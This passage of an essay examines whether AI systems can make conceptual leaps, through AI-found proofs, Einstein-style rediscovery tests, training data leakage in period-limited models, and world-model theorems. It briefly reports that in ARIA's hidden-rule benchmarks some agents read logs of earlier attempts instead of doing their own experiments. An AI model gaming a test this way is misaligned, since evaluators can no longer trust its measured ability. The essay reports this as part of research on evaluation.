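steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Anthropic published its own refutation, for which a Claude model had found the main algorithm without human input.

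In November, AI produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. The generalized version extends this to a large family of related functions. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean code. A computer can check it within hours, but mathematicians expect it may take years to understand.

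By Zahavy's definitions, none of these results can contain a jump. A proof derives its conclusion from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so it counts as deduction however original it is. Galois's work on equations is also deduction by this standard, although he had to invent a new kind of object to find it. A new definition can make an argument short enough to find and understand, even though it does not change what the axioms imply. Zahavy's division between deduction and abduction has no category for this kind of invention.

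Gangloff draws a more useful distinction between searching for an object of a known kind and inventing a new kind. In August, he observed that nearly all the headline results from systems that choose what to search for were counterexamples and constructions, which belong to the first group. He suspects that language models recombine moves they have learned, which suits such searches but does not produce a new kind of object.

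The Exponential Time Hypothesis fits his pattern quite well, because a single fast algorithm, which is a familiar kind of object, is enough to refute it. The generalized Riemann hypothesis fits less well, because it covers infinitely many zeros and no single example could prove it. Its proof may still not have needed a new concept, since a general statement can also follow from a very long combination of known steps.

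Gangloff proposes a rough test for telling a new concept from a new counterexample. A counterexample is usually long and specific to its problem, whereas a concept is usually short and makes it possible to prove results that nobody could prove before. Applying the test to the proof would mean searching its 17 million lines for a short definition that a great many later steps depend on, then seeing whether mathematicians use it elsewhere. Gangloff admits that this kind of novelty becomes clear only in retrospect. He also says that his claim about the limits of recombination would be refuted if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable. For now, the claim remains possible but unproven.

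The proofs leave a different kind of creativity untested, because people had stated all of these conjectures. Gangloff's example of inventing the right question is a curve that the mathematician Gerhard Frey considered in the 1980s. Suppose that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so that whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for some *n* greater than 2. Frey used these numbers to build the curve

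*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ⁿ)(*x* + *b*ⁿ)

and argued that it would have such strange properties that it should break another conjecture. Kenneth Ribet later proved this link, and Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, then proved enough of the other conjecture to rule the curve out. Frey had imagined an object in order to learn from its consequences, rather like Einstein with his falling observer, but the object was an equation. An AI that made a comparable move unprompted would be better evidence against Zahavy than a much longer proof of an existing conjecture.

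### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested testing the jump by training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard success as a sign of AGI. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version, in which an AI tries to rediscover a known breakthrough from what people knew before it.

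A training cutoff of 1911 is too late to test Zahavy's claim. By then Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to predict the bending of starlight, so a model trained on all the physics of the time would have the jump in its training data.

| Training text ends | What a well-informed model would already know | What it would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Newton's and Maxwell's theories | Special relativity and everything after it |
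| 1906 | Special relativity | The equivalence principle and everything after it |
| 1911 | The equivalence principle and a first prediction for starlight | Curved spacetime and the final equations |
| 1930 | General relativity | Later physics |

Passing with a 1911 cutoff would be extraordinary, but much of it would be work that Zahavy already concedes language models can do. The end of 1906 would be the right cutoff for testing the jump itself.

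Removing Einstein's work from the training text is necessary because a language model can recognize a famous discovery even in disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI pairs of competing explanations from three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair contrasted Einstein's account of moving bodies with Hendrik Lorentz's, which used the same formula but explained it by a medium that carries light. With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of trials. When the researchers renamed everything, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance.

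Relativity was the exception. The model identified it in every trial, because the factor

1/√(1 − *v*²)

with speeds measured relative to that of light, gives it away whatever the symbols are called. This was a fairly small model and a test with only five episodes. It still shows how easily success on a historical problem can come from memory.

Several groups have therefore trained models only on old texts. Michael Hla's pre-1900 model, Machina Mirabilis, is the one that mostly failed when he described the elevator to it. He wanted it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Science and Technology Daily notes that this comes close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it further.

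Hla had trouble keeping later text out of the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the Hugging Face description of one of his models, states that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. For a stricter version, he started again from a base model trained only on pre-1900 text, continued its training on physics texts filtered for anachronisms, and planned to train it further on examples and then with rewards. The reward stage could also leak modern knowledge. If the grading relies on modern physics, the rewards can steer the model towards the right answer even though no modern text enters the training data.

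The stricter model has 3.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its failures may be due more to its size and limited training data than to the limits of language models in general. It also faced a harder task than Einstein did in 1907, because it had to work without special relativity.

Nick Levine and his colleagues trained a larger model, Talkie. *Introducing talkie* reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. The team suggests studying whether such models can invent things from after their cutoff, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes its report as raising Hassabis's question about 1911. Talkie can't be used to answer that question, because general relativity was well known by 1930. It also sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, which means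 that later knowledge got into its training data. Misdated texts in the archives are one likely source. If only one token in ten thousand came from a later text, the training data would still include 26 million such tokens, or about two hundred books' worth.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model of this kind. Its cutoff also falls after Einstein published the equivalence principle.

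Nobody has yet run a clean version of Hassabis's test, and either result would be hard to interpret. The model might succeed because of leaked text in its training data, or fail because it is small and had too little training text. Researchers could attribute a failure to the lack of a simulator only if they gave the same model one and showed that it then succeeded.

Invented worlds avoid the leaks in historical tests. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using both. It argues that if AI systems can find simple theories in invented worlds and rediscover old ones, but produce no comparable new theories in real physics, the obstacle may be that the remaining laws are too complicated or too hard to test.

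ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds speculative research, has tried language model agents on worlds with hidden rules. It found that these tests can leak as well. When earlier logs were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. In one of its two benchmarks, ARIA also counts only the best of three runs in each world. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs would then appear to succeed in

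1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

of the worlds. This is a reasonable way to measure what an agent can do at its best, but it says less about how dependably it discovers things.

### World models inside agents

These tests are all based on the assumption that a language model has no world model. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind cast doubt on that assumption by proving that a sufficiently general agent must contain a predictive model of its environment.

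The theorem has demanding conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully. What happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. It must also be competent at every goal that combines up to *n* steps, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out an estimate whose error is at most

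√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. It shrinks as the agent handles longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a lever might open a door with an unknown probability. Before pulling it a hundred times, the agent must bet that the door will open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" when *k* is large. If it switches at around 70, the door must open about 70% of the time, so the agent's choices reveal the probability even if it never stated it. The argument does not work for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, and Richens and his colleagues show that such an agent can do well without a world model.

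A language model that only continues text does not obviously meet these conditions. One that completes long tasks on a computer comes closer, though it rarely observes everything that matters, and no real agent is competent at every goal. To the extent that the theorem applies, such an agent has a model of files and programs, but perhaps not of falling bodies. The theorem therefore makes it harder to describe language models as a class of system that manipulates words without any model of what its actions will do, but it does not show that they understand physics.

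The theorem also offers little support for Zahavy's remedy. A world model in the theorem's sense is a set of probabilities, and an agent could predict perfectly how balls fall in both of Einstein's cabins without containing the statement that the cabins are equivalent, much as Newtonian physicists could predict the falls without having formulated that equivalence.

Some newer systems write their world models as programs. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must learn by playing. The agent can write a program that predicts what each action will do, compare the predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. The program is a simulator in Zahavy's sense, since the agent can intervene in it, but it is text that a person can read. Such a system can build a simulator without being given one, although the simulator covers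 only one game and not the physical world.

In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an agent explores an unknown environment and writes hypotheses about its rules in Python. It then organizes them into a compact set of objects and rules and restates these in Lean, where it can prove what is impossible as well as what is possible. In the sliding-tile puzzle known as the fifteen puzzle, for example, a short argument about odd and even rearrangements proves that a player can never swap two tiles and leave the rest in place, which no amount of play would prove.

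Zahavy calls translating simulation into formal axioms the critical bottleneck, and this system does a modest version of that without generating any video. However, it formalizes only the rules that explain its own observations. An agent following the same procedure in the two cabins in 1907 could have written down Newton's mechanics, proved that it accounted for every falling ball, and stopped there.
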